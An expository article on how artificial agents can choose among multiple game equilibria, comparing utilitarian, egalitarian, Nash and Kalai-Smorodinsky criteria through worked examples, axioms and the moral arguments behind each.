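# How artificial agents can choose fairly among several equilibria

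## Why a game can have several equilibria, and where fairness comes in

Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that deals with games that have several equilibria. An outcome is an equilibrium when it is stable, meaning that no participant can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Many ordinary dealings have more than one equilibrium. For example, two states may be choosing between two treaties that favour different sides, though both states would rather sign either treaty than none. A rule for choosing among equilibria also determines how the participants divide the gains from cooperation, which is why equilibrium selection raises questions of fairness.

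Three such rules recur in work on artificial agents. Under the utilitarian criterion, the players choose the equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs. Under the egalitarian criterion, they choose the one that is best for the worst-off player. Under the Nash bargaining criterion, they choose the one with the largest product of the players' gains.

### Players, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. For an artificial agent, the payoff is usually the reward that its designers programmed. If the players each move once, at the same time, the whole game fits in a table. The table below comes from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021). It shows a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, a textbook game in which two people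 want to go to a concert together but prefer different concerts. Player 1's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Both players choosing B (BB) is an equilibrium because player 1 would fall from 4 to 0 by switching alone, and player 2 from 1 to 0. Both choosing S (SS) is also an equilibrium because either player would fall from 2 to 0 by switching alone. If the players choose differently, either would gain by switching alone, so neither mismatch is an equilibrium.

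There is a third equilibrium, in which the players randomise. If player 1 chooses B two thirds of the time, player 2 expects 2/3 from either action. If player 2 chooses B one third of the time, player 1 expects 4/3 from either action. Neither can gain by changing, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. But the players choose different actions five times in nine, and their expected payoffs of 4/3 and 2/3 are lower for each than at BB or SS. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a similar game where the payoff at a Nash equilibrium can be 2 or 0.67, and concludes that reporting an algorithm's convergence to a Nash equilibrium is not a claim about its performance.

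An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. BB and SS are both Pareto-optimal, but the randomising equilibrium is not. In some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, no outcome is both an equilibrium and Pareto-optimal. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

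### Shared signals

So far each player has chosen independently, but a shared signal such as a traffic light can coordinate their choices. Two drivers approach a crossing. Each would rather go than wait, and a crash is the worst result for both. The light shows green to one and red to the other. Each driver can infer from their own light what the other will do, so the one who sees red does best to stop and the one who sees green does best to go. Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal selects a combination of actions by lottery and each player, when told its own part, does best to follow it.

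Signals of this kind can do better than any Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán gives a version of the crossing in which two drivers who both yield get 6 each, a driver who goes while the other yields gets 7 against 2, and a collision gives both 0. The best Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of about 9.33. The total rises to 10.5 if a mediator tells both drivers to yield half the time and otherwise picks one at random to go while the other yields. A driver told to go knows that the other is yielding, so it obeys. A driver told to yield knows that the other is twice as likely to yield as to go. At those odds, going and yielding have the same expected payoff, so it has no reason to disobey. In software, the mediator can be as simple as a random number that every agent reads before acting, though the agents then depend on having that number when they run.

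A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker form of correlated equilibrium, in which players decide whether to obey a signal before they see the move it assigns them. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the signal always assigns both players the same move, and each move comes up a third of the time. A player who must decide in advance gains nothing by refusing, because obeying and playing any fixed move both average zero. But a player who has already seen "rock" knows that the opponent has rock too, and would switch to paper. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. The weaker notion matters because many learning rules lead to it. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action. When agents keep their long-run regret near zero, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.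 The two notions coincide when there are two players with two actions each, as in the running example.

Return to that example and let a shared signal announce "both B" with probability p and "both S" otherwise. A player who hears B knows that the other has heard B too, and disobeying would bring 0 instead of 4 or 1. The same goes for S, where disobeying would bring 0 instead of 2. So every such lottery is a correlated equilibrium, whatever p is. Player 1 expects 4p + 2(1 − p) and player 2 expects p + 2(1 − p), which gives the payoffs

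(2 + 2p, 2 − p).

As p runs from 0 to 1, these payoffs trace a straight line from (2, 2) to (4, 1). A fair coin, p = 1/2, gives (3, 1.5). Along the line, player 1 gains two units for each unit player 2 gives up, and no way of playing the game yields payoffs beyond it. Every point on the line is thus both stable and Pareto-optimal, so neither test helps choose p.

### Games over time, and the cost of failing to agree

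Most learning agents act many times in a changing environment. The standard model of this is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, in which the agents' joint actions affect both their rewards and the next state. Stastny and colleagues use one in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid and collect coins. The state consists of the positions of the agents and coins, and some coins can be collected only if both agents arrive together. An agent's payoff is its total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

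The simplest Markov game has a single state, so the players face the same table every round. In the running example with a discount factor of 0.9, always playing BB gives player 1 a total of 40 and player 2 a total of 10, while always playing SS gives each player 20. Taking turns, with BB first, gives them about 30.5 and 14.7. A fair coin in every round would give 30 and 15, so agents with a memory but no shared signal can come close to the coin's payoffs by alternating.

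Measuring each player's gain from an agreement also requires a disagreement point, which is the payoffs the players get if they fail to coordinate. Even this small game has two reasonable candidates. One is the mismatch payoff, (0, 0). The other is the pair of security values, the payoffs each player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Player 1 can secure 4/3 by choosing B a third of the time, and player 2 can secure 2/3 by choosing B two thirds of the time. The choice of disagreement point affects whether an outcome looks like an even split. Measured from (0, 0), SS gives both players a gain of 2, but measured from the security values, it gives player 1 a gain of 2/3 and player 2 a gain of 4/3. Garrido-Merchán observes that designers have to specify this fallback but usually leave it implicit.

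### Three kinds of coordination problem

A game is a coordination problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players can reach only by coordinating. How hard the problem is depends on whose interests the equilibria serve. The table compares the running example with two easier games, all from Stastny and colleagues. In all three, the players get nothing if their choices don't match.

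| Game | Both B | Both S | Shared fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric conflict | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Asymmetric conflict | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

In a pure coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, no player prefers one equilibrium to another, so the players have nothing to argue about. They may still fail to coordinate if they lack a convention or a clear channel of communication.

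The two lower games are bargaining problems, meaning that the players rank the Pareto-optimal equilibria differently. In the symmetric one, the players' positions are interchangeable: for every pair of payoffs they can reach, they can also reach the same pair reversed. An obvious compromise is to choose the concert by a shared fair coin, which gives both players the same expected payoff and does not lower their total, since every lottery between the two concerts sums to 5. A welfare function is a formula that scores an outcome from all players' payoffs together, and it is impartial if the score stays the same when the players swap places. Stastny and colleagues conclude that every impartial welfare function recommends the coin. That is a little too strong, because a formula that scored only the best-off player would be impartial but would score the coin below either concert. For any impartial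 criterion that does not reward inequality, no outcome scores higher than the coin. The coin must be shared because, without a common signal, the only equilibrium that treats the players alike is the one in which they randomise independently, which gives each of them 1.2 instead of 2.5.

Impartiality can also help rank equilibria in asymmetric games. Suppose two equilibria pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). Swapping the players' payoffs in the second gives (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). Anyone who accepts that it shouldn't matter which player gets which payoff, and that an outcome better for everyone is better, must therefore rank (15, 10) above (1, 11), even though player 2 prefers (1, 11).

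The same argument fails in the running example, because swapping the players in (4, 1) gives (1, 4), and neither is better or worse for both players than (2, 2). The three criteria also lead to different equilibria here. BB has the largest sum, SS gives the worst-off player the most, and a fair coin flip between them gives the largest product, measured from (0, 0). All three are Pareto-optimal, and each is supported by a respectable principle.

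### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists worried about multiple equilibria long before anyone trained agents to play games. Nash's argument for his concept began from the premise that a rational prediction should be unique, and van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, asks how it can be unique when a game has several equilibria. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten addressed this problem in 1988 with a theory that relies largely on two comparisons and is meant to assign exactly one equilibrium to every game using only its mathematical structure.

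One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. It risk-dominates the other if it is the safer choice for players who are unsure which of the two their partners will play. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger.

The usual illustration is the stag hunt. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, and two who settle for hares get 2 each. If they split up, the one chasing the stag gets 0 and the one chasing hares gets 3. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because both hunters get more there. But a hunter who abandons it alone loses only 1, while one who abandons the hare equilibrium alone loses 2. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 1 for stag and 4 for hares, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. Going for the stag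 makes sense only if the partner will do so with probability above two thirds. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, with arguments that van Damme finds not fully convincing, and in 1995 Harsanyi changed his mind in favour of risk dominance.

None of this helps much with the division of gains. Payoff dominance requires unanimity, and a bargaining problem is by definition a case where the players rank the equilibria differently. Risk dominance gives a tie in the running example, since the losses from deviating are 4 and 1 at BB and 2 and 2 at SS, and both products are 4. A tie in symmetric conflict is one of the axioms from which Harsanyi and Selten derive risk dominance. Their theory then selects that game's randomising equilibrium, because a unique solution to a symmetric game has to be symmetric. This equilibrium pays each player 1.2, which is less than either would get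 by giving in to the other.

The deeper problem is that risk dominance depends on payoffs that have no bearing on who deserves what. If player 1 in the running example gets 1 instead of 0 when it chooses S and player 2 chooses B, it loses only 3 by leaving BB. The product there drops to 3 and SS becomes risk-dominant, even though the payoffs at BB and SS haven't changed. The test multiplies losses much as Nash's bargaining criterion multiplies gains, and when every mismatch pays zero, the product of losses equals the product of gains at both BB and SS. But the losses in the test come from one player's slip, not from a breakdown of the agreement, and the test compares two existing equilibria without considering the lotteries between them. It measures how well an equilibrium withstands doubt about the partner, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the split is fair.

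### Why learned agents make the choice pressing

People who face a bargaining problem can talk, appeal to custom or walk away. An agent trained by reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour through trial and error to collect more reward, and it finishes training with a way of playing already fixed. If training settles on an equilibrium, it settles on a particular one, whether or not the principal (the person or organisation that builds or deploys the agent and whose interests it serves) considered which one it should be. Two agents trained in separate runs may settle on different equilibria.

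Incidental features of training can decide which equilibrium agents reach. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) explains how this happens in the stag hunt just described. Early in training, an agent's partner acts almost at random. Against a partner that picks each action half the time, hunting the stag yields 2 on average and hunting hares yields 2.5, so the agent shifts towards hares. That makes the stag less attractive to the partner, which shifts as well, and the pair ends up in the equilibrium with the lower payoff for both. More training may not undo this. For a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs, Garrido-Merchán computed that two learners that usually pick the action with the higher payoff but occasionally err would spend more than 99.99% of their time at the risk-dominant hare equilibrium,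 provided errors were rare enough.

In the stag hunt, the result can be called a mistake because both players prefer the other equilibrium. That isn't so in the running example, where the players prefer different equilibria. Suppose both agents start by choosing B half the time, and each adjusts that probability in small steps, in proportion to the difference in expected payoff between its two actions. Player 1 expects 2 from B and 1 from S, so it moves towards B. Player 2 expects 0.5 from B and 1 from S, so it moves towards S, at half the speed. Once player 1 chooses B more than two thirds of the time, B becomes the better action for player 2, which then moves towards B as well. Player 1 reaches that point before player 2 has moved far enough towards S to make S the better action for player 1. The agents therefore end at BB, where player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1.

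If an engineer triples player 2's rewards, perhaps just by recording them in different units, the game's equilibria stay the same. But player 2 now moves faster than player 1, player 1 is the one who turns round, and the pair ends at SS.

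## What each criterion selects, worked through in numbers

A selection criterion takes the payoffs on offer and picks one outcome. Let x₁ and x₂ be what the two players get from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs at the disagreement point. The utilitarian criterion picks the agreement with the largest

x₁ + x₂.

The egalitarian criterion, which goes back in this form to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), picks the one with the largest

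min(x₁ − d₁, x₂ − d₂),

the smaller of the two gains. The Nash bargaining criterion comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Among the agreements that leave neither player below its disagreement payoff, it picks the one with the largest

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂).

A fourth rule often appears beside these three. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, compared each player's gain with the most that player could hope for. If a₁ and a₂ are the players' best payoffs among agreements that leave neither below its disagreement payoff, the rule maximises

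min((x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁), (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂)).

In the running example, a shared lottery that announces "both B" with probability p gives payoffs of (2 + 2p, 2 − p). The disagreement point is the mismatch payoff, (0, 0). The sum of the payoffs is 4 + p, which is largest at p = 1. The smaller payoff is 2 − p, which is largest at p = 0. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is largest at p = 1/2. The players' highest possible payoffs are 4 and 2, and a fair coin gives each player three quarters of their maximum, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also selects p = 1/2.

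| Criterion | p | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Egalitarian | 0 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The Nash criterion maximizes the product of the two payoffs, so it selects the point where raising either player's payoff by one percent would lower the other's by at least one percent. The fair coin meets this condition. Raising p by 0.01 from there adds 0.02 to player 1's payoff of 3 and takes 0.01 from player 2's payoff of 1.5, and both changes are two thirds of one percent.

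### Changing the units

A change of units can lead two learners to a different equilibrium, and it also changes what some of the criteria select. The table gives the p that each criterion selects after various changes to the running example.

| Change to the game | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Player 1's payoffs halved | any | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
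| Player 1's payoffs divided by four | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Square root of player 1's payoffs | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Disagreement point (4/3, 2/3) | 1 | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Disagreement point (1, 0) | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 4/7 |

Dividing player 1's payoffs by four turns BB into (1, 1) and SS into (0.5, 2). SS now has the larger sum and BB the larger minimum, so the utilitarian and egalitarian criteria swap choices. The Nash choice does not change, because every product is also divided by four. Anyone who uses the sum or the minimum therefore has to decide how a unit of one agent's reward compares with a unit of another's, if the two can be compared at all.

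Halving player 1's payoffs makes every lottery sum to 3, and the fair coin then gives each player 1.5, so the coin is a utilitarian choice and also the egalitarian one. This is an instance of a theorem from 1969, recounted in *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2019). Lloyd Shapley showed that the Nash solution is the only one that maximises both the sum and the minimum after a suitable rescaling of the players' payoffs. It follows that the Nash outcome also lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian ones on the original scale. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* (Rachmilevitch, 2015) proves versions of the claim in its title, but in the running example the compromise is even, with the coin falling half a unit short of both the best sum and the best minimum.

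*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) removes the sum's dependence on units by rescaling each player's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding. In the running example, BB becomes (1, 0.5) and SS becomes (0.5, 1). Every lottery over the two then has a sum of 1.5, so the criterion can't choose among them. Maximising the smaller of the rescaled payoffs instead gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice.

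Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes what the Nash criterion selects, but other changes can. Suppose player 1's designers replace its payoffs with their square roots, so 4 becomes 2 and 2 becomes about 1.41. Player 1 still ranks BB above SS and SS above a mismatch, but it is now risk-averse, meaning it prefers a guaranteed payoff to a gamble with the same average. The product is now about 2.83 at SS, 2.56 for the coin and 2 at BB, so the Nash criterion selects SS, player 2's favourite.

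Player 2's advantage here is typical. Kıbrıs (2008) writes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that a player in a two-person problem does better under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. This gives players a reason to misreport their payoffs. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, and each does best to appear as tolerant of risk as it can. The Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2 if both report payoffs that are linear in the tariff, but at 1/3 if the candidate, which wants a high tariff, reports the square root instead.

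### Changing the disagreement point

Sources define the disagreement point differently. Nash uses the outcome in which the bargainers don't cooperate. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, uses the most each player can obtain alone. Stastny and colleagues multiply raw payoffs, which is the same as setting the disagreement point at zero.

With the security values (4/3, 2/3) as the disagreement point, player 1 gains 2/3 + 2p in the running example and player 2 gains 4/3 − p. The egalitarian choice equalises these gains at p = 2/9, where each player gains 10/9 and the payoffs are about (2.44, 1.78). This choice has moved in player 1's favour because player 1 has the better fallback. The Nash choice stays at (3, 1.5) only because the security values happen to lie on the straight line from (0, 0) to that point.

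If player 1 instead received 1 from every mismatch and player 2 still received nothing, the disagreement point would be (1, 0). The Nash choice would then move to p = 3/4, with payoffs of (3.5, 1.25). Player 1 would gain half a unit because of a mismatch payoff it never receives. Under every rule here except the utilitarian one, an agent can gain by improving its own disagreement payoff.

The sum ignores the disagreement point, so it can select an agreement that one player would be better off refusing. In Nash's barter example, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them, and each object has a value to each of them. The total gain from trade is largest, at 18, when every object they value differently goes to the one who values it more. They value the other three equally, so who gets those doesn't affect the total. One division with this total leaves Bill 20 better off and Jack 2 worse off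 than without trade. The product selects a trade that gains Bill 12 and Jack 5. If lotteries are allowed, the egalitarian criterion selects gains of 6.75 each. Kıbrıs notes that the sum can be repaired by considering only agreements that leave no one below the disagreement point.

### One family from the sum to the minimum

The three main criteria are members of a family that engineers use to share capacity in communication networks. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, take it over for learning agents. The criterion, called alpha-fairness, maximises the sum over players of

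x^(1 − α) / (1 − α),

with log x in place of this expression when α = 1. At α = 0 the score is the plain sum. At α = 1 it is the sum of logarithms, which is largest where the product is largest. As α grows, low payoffs weigh more and more heavily, and the choice approaches the one that maximises the minimum.

In the running example, player 1 gains two units for each unit player 2 gives up. Setting the marginal gain in score equal to the marginal loss gives

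(2 + 2p) / (2 − p) = 2^(1/α).

At α = 1, the payoff ratio is 2 and p = 1/2. At α = 2, the ratio is about 1.41 and p is about 0.24, with payoffs of roughly (2.49, 1.76). At α = 10, p falls to about 0.05. As α decreases, p rises to its maximum of 1 at α = 1/2, so every α from 0 to 1/2 selects BB.

Ju and colleagues illustrate the family of criteria with two jobs that compete for one machine, one earning more than the other. If the first job earns 3 per hour on the machine and the second earns 1, maximising the sum of their earnings gives the first job all the time. Maximising the product gives each job half the time, whatever the rates are. Maximising the minimum gives the first job a quarter of the time, so both earn an average of 0.75 per hour.

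The formula also shows why only the product selects the same outcome whatever units each player's payoffs are measured in. If α is not 1, multiplying one player's payoffs by c multiplies that player's term by c^(1 − α), which changes its weight relative to the other player's. At α = 1 the change only adds log c to every outcome's score, so the same outcome still has the highest score.

The criterion at the far end of the family uses only the minimum payoff, so it ranks (2, 2) and (3, 2) equally, although the second is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, compares the worst-off players first and, if they tie, the next worst-off, so it picks (3, 2).

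The egalitarian criterion can require one player to lose a lot so that the worst-off player gains a little, and using leximin doesn't change this. Suppose there are two equilibria, with payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). Impartiality favours the first. If the players can use a lottery, the egalitarian criterion still puts probability one third on the second, because that gives both players 10.33. Compared with (15, 10), player 1 loses 4.67 and player 2 gains 0.33. Maximising either the sum or the product of the payoffs selects (15, 10) with certainty.

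### The axioms

We can also compare the criteria by the general requirements, or axioms, that they meet. The table gives the main axioms for two players who can use lotteries, following Kıbrıs and Rachmilevitch. The egalitarian column refers to Kalai's version, which gives both players exactly the same gain.

| Axiom | Requirement | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
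| Pareto optimality | No other outcome is better for one player and worse for none | yes | weak form | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | If the players' positions are interchangeable, they get the same | yes, if ties are split evenly | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | Changing a player's units or zero point doesn't change the outcome | no | no | yes | yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing outcomes that the rule didn't choose doesn't change the choice | yes | yes | yes | no |
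| Individual monotonicity | New outcomes don't hurt a player if the other player's best possible payoff stays the same | no | yes | no | yes |
| Strong monotonicity | New outcomes don't hurt anyone | no | yes | no | no |

The "weak form" of Pareto optimality rules out an outcome only if another would make every player better off. Equal gains can violate the full form. If the only agreement pays (3, 2), the rule discards one unit of player 1's payoff to reach (2, 2). Leximin avoids this waste but violates strong monotonicity. If the outcome (2.5, 2.5) is added to the same problem, leximin selects it instead of (3, 2), and player 1 loses half a unit.

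The main dispute is between independence and monotonicity. Suppose an outside rule limits the lottery in the running example to p ≤ 1/2. The Nash choice stays at p = 1/2 because that option is still available. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the choice moves to p = 2/7, with payoffs of about (2.57, 1.71), because player 1's highest possible payoff has dropped from 4 to 3. Whether that move is reasonable depends on whether the lost outcomes were irrelevant. Player 1 could fairly say that they were never going to happen, while player 2 could fairly say that losing them weakens player 1's claim. For this reason, Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the neutral name "contraction independence", and reports that Nash had expressed some misgivings about the axiom by 1953.

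The Nash criterion can leave a player worse off when that player's payoffs improve. If player 2's payoff at BB rises from 1 to 1.4 and no other payoff changes, the product is largest at BB, where it is 5.6. Player 2 then gets 1.4 instead of the 1.5 it got from the coin. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives (3.25, 1.625) in the changed game, which is better for both players than before.

Each criterion is the only one that satisfies a particular set of axioms. Nash's satisfies the first four in the table. Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies the first three and individual monotonicity. Kalai's egalitarian rule satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, strong monotonicity and a weaker form of scale invariance that covers only shifts in the zero point.

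According to *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that the utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum, is the only one with a certain kind of time independence when the players don't yet know which bargaining problem they will face. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether they face the running example or its mirror image, in which player 2 is the one who can get 4. The utilitarian rule gives each player 2.5 on average, whether they settle the matter before or after the toss. The egalitarian and Nash rules also give each player 2.5 if they settle it before, but waiting reduces the average to 2 under the egalitarian rule and 2.25 under the Nash rule. Two agents that use either the egalitarian or the Nash rule and expect to meet in many different games would therefore both do better by applying it once to the whole series than to each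 game separately.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, extend the axiomatic method to agents that act over many steps. They prove that, if each state offers at least four actions, the product of the agents' expected total rewards is the only measure that satisfies their four axioms, up to relabelling of the scores. Maximising the minimum fails two of the four, Pareto optimality and a version of independence. This is consistent with the table above because their independence axiom is much stronger than Nash's. It requires the comparison between two policies to depend only on the ratio of each agent's rewards under the two, which by itself rules out any measure that is sensitive to units. Someone who thinks the size of a gain matters, and not only its ratio to what the agent had, has no reason to accept this axiom.

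### Why Nash's axioms lead to the product

Nash's short proof shows why four requirements, none of which involves multiplication, single out a product. We put the disagreement point at (0, 0) and find the outcome with the largest product of payoffs. Scale invariance then lets us change each player's units so that this outcome becomes (1, 1). In the running example, this means dividing player 1's payoffs by 3 and player 2's by 1.5.

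In the new units, no available outcome has a sum above 2. If one did, the players could use a lottery that usually gave (1, 1) and occasionally gave that outcome. If the probability of that outcome were small enough, the lottery's product would be above 1, but (1, 1) was chosen because it has the largest product.

All the available outcomes therefore lie on or below the line where the payoffs sum to 2. They fit inside a larger problem that is symmetric between the players and has its upper edge on that line. The solution to the larger problem is (1, 1), because symmetry requires equal payoffs and Pareto optimality requires a point on the edge. Since (1, 1) is also one of the available outcomes, it is the solution to the smaller problem too, by independence of irrelevant alternatives. Changing back to the original units gives the outcome with the largest product.

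The running example doesn't need the larger problem, because in the new units BB is (4/3, 2/3) and SS is (2/3, 4/3), which are already mirror images. Symmetry, Pareto optimality and scale invariance are therefore enough to select the fair coin. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule satisfies all three, so the two rules agree here.

Dropping symmetry opens up a range of answers. Kıbrıs describes weighted versions of the Nash rule, which maximise

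(x₁ − d₁)^w (x₂ − d₂)^(1 − w),

where w stands for player 1's bargaining power. In the running example, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the choice is p = 3w − 1 for any w between 1/3 and 2/3. A weight of 2/3 gives BB and a weight of 1/3 gives SS. Every point on the line is thus a weighted Nash solution for some weight, and a designer who is free to set the weights is free to choose the outcome.

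### Without a shared lottery

Nash's proof requires lotteries, which make the set of payoffs convex, so every point on the straight line between two available payoffs is also available. Agents without a shared signal may have only separate points to choose from.

In a single round of the running example without a signal, the sum still picks BB and the minimum still picks SS. The product is 4 at both and 8/9 at the randomising equilibrium, so the Nash criterion leaves BB and SS tied. *Proportional Nash solutions* observes that such ties are typical of non-convex problems and proposes an extra step, based on the Kalai-Smorodinsky idea, to exclude some of the tied outcomes. No such step can help here, because BB and SS are mirror images once the players' units are adjusted, so any rule that ignores units and treats the players alike must leave them tied.

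Small errors also matter more without a shared lottery. The product favours BB if player 2's payoff there is 1.01 instead of 1, and SS if it is 0.99, so a one percent error in estimating that payoff can move player 1's payoff from 4 to 2. With a shared lottery, the same error moves p by only about 0.01.

Requiring equal gains can rule out every agreement. If the only agreements give the players (4, 1) and (3, 2), they gain equally only by failing to coordinate. The version that maximises the smaller gain picks (3, 2).

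### Three or more players

The formulas extend easily to more players by adding, multiplying or taking the minimum over all of them, but some of the good properties no longer hold.

With three players, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can select an outcome that is not Pareto optimal. Suppose the players can reach (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) or any lottery between them, and get (0, 0, 0) if they disagree. The rule makes each player's gain proportional to the most that player could get, which is 1 for all three, so their gains must be equal. The best equal gains are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), even though a fair coin toss between the two outcomes would give (0.5, 0.5, 1). *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* proves that no rule can restore Pareto optimality and keep the other properties that uniquely identify the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule for two players.

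The Nash criterion can fail a minimal test that Rachmilevitch (2019) proposes for any compromise between the sum and the minimum. When new outcomes become available, the rule may move to one with a lower sum only if the minimum rises, and to one with a lower minimum only if the sum rises. Otherwise utilitarians could lose without egalitarians gaining, or the reverse.

With two players, the product always passes. The product is the smaller payoff times the larger, and the larger is the sum minus the smaller. If neither the sum nor the minimum rises and at least one of them falls, the product can't rise, so maximising it gives no reason to move. Rachmilevitch proves that every rule that maximises a symmetric, strictly concave welfare function (roughly, one that treats the players alike and favours more equal splits of the same total) passes for two players and fails for three or more.

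The Nash product can fail by favoring an agreement that lowers both the total and the worst-off player's payoff. Three players have one possible agreement, which pays (50, 12, 11), and get nothing if they disagree. Then a second agreement becomes available, which pays (40, 20, 10). The product rises from 6,600 to 8,000, and no lottery between the two agreements gives a higher product, so the Nash criterion switches to the new one. The total falls from 73 to 70 and the lowest payoff from 11 to 10, and only the middle player gains. This can happen with three players because the sum and the minimum don't determine the middle payoff, whereas with two players they determine both payoffs.

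Changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. Rachmilevitch shows that, for three or more players, only one rule passes the test and also satisfies symmetry, scale invariance and a mild form of independence. That rule always gives the players their disagreement payoffs.

Maximising the product can also protect individual players less as their number grows. Mandal and Gan prove that with n agents, the policy with the largest product gives every agent at least 1/n of what it would get under the policy that maximises the minimum, and that no better guarantee is possible. With two agents the guarantee is half, and player 2 in the running example gets more than that, 1.5 out of 2. With ten agents the guarantee is only a tenth.

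## The moral case for each criterion

A player who does badly under a criterion can fairly ask why anyone should use it. Amartya Sen's *On Economic Inequality* (1973) describes a case that makes this question hard to answer. Two people share an income, and one has a disability and so gets half as much well-being as the other from any amount. For example, suppose the income is 100, the well-being of the person without the disability is the square root of what they receive, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The three criteria then divide the money very differently.

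| Criterion | Disabled person's income | Other person's income | Disabled person's well-being | Other person's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 20 | 80 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Egalitarian | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Sen used the case against the utilitarian criterion, which gives the disabled person the least money because money does less good there. But it also raises problems for the other criteria. The Nash criterion would split the income evenly even if the disability cut well-being to a tenth, because multiplying one person's payoffs by a constant never changes which outcome has the largest product. The egalitarian criterion does respond to need, but with well-being cut to a tenth, it would give the disabled person 99 of the 100 and leave both people with almost no well-being.

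### The largest total

Harsanyi gave two arguments for the sum. One is a theorem, published in 1955, about a moral observer who ranks options for a whole group. It assumes that the observer and each person in the group have preferences over lotteries that obey the standard axioms of expected utility, so each of them values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability. It also assumes that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in the group is. Harsanyi proved that such an observer must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

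The reasoning is short in outline. Because of the last assumption, the observer's score for an option can depend only on people's payoffs. Mixing two options in a lottery averages those payoffs, and it must also average the observer's scores. A function that always turns averages into averages is linear, so apart from a constant the score has the form

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂.

The product isn't linear. In the running example, it is 4 for BB, 4 for SS and 4.5 for a fair coin toss between them, so someone who ranks by the product is indifferent between the two concerts but prefers the coin toss to either.

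Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair-minded person might well have that preference. In the symmetric version of the concert game, BB pays (3, 2) and SS pays (2, 3). The payoffs sum to 5 whether the pair always goes to player 1's favourite concert or tosses a coin each time, so a utilitarian has no reason to toss. Diamond thought that the coin is better because it gives both players a chance, and that the observer therefore needn't obey the axioms. Harsanyi replied that people who choose on behalf of others must still follow the rules of rational choice. I doubt either side could persuade the other, since they disagree about whether a fair procedure has value apart from its results.

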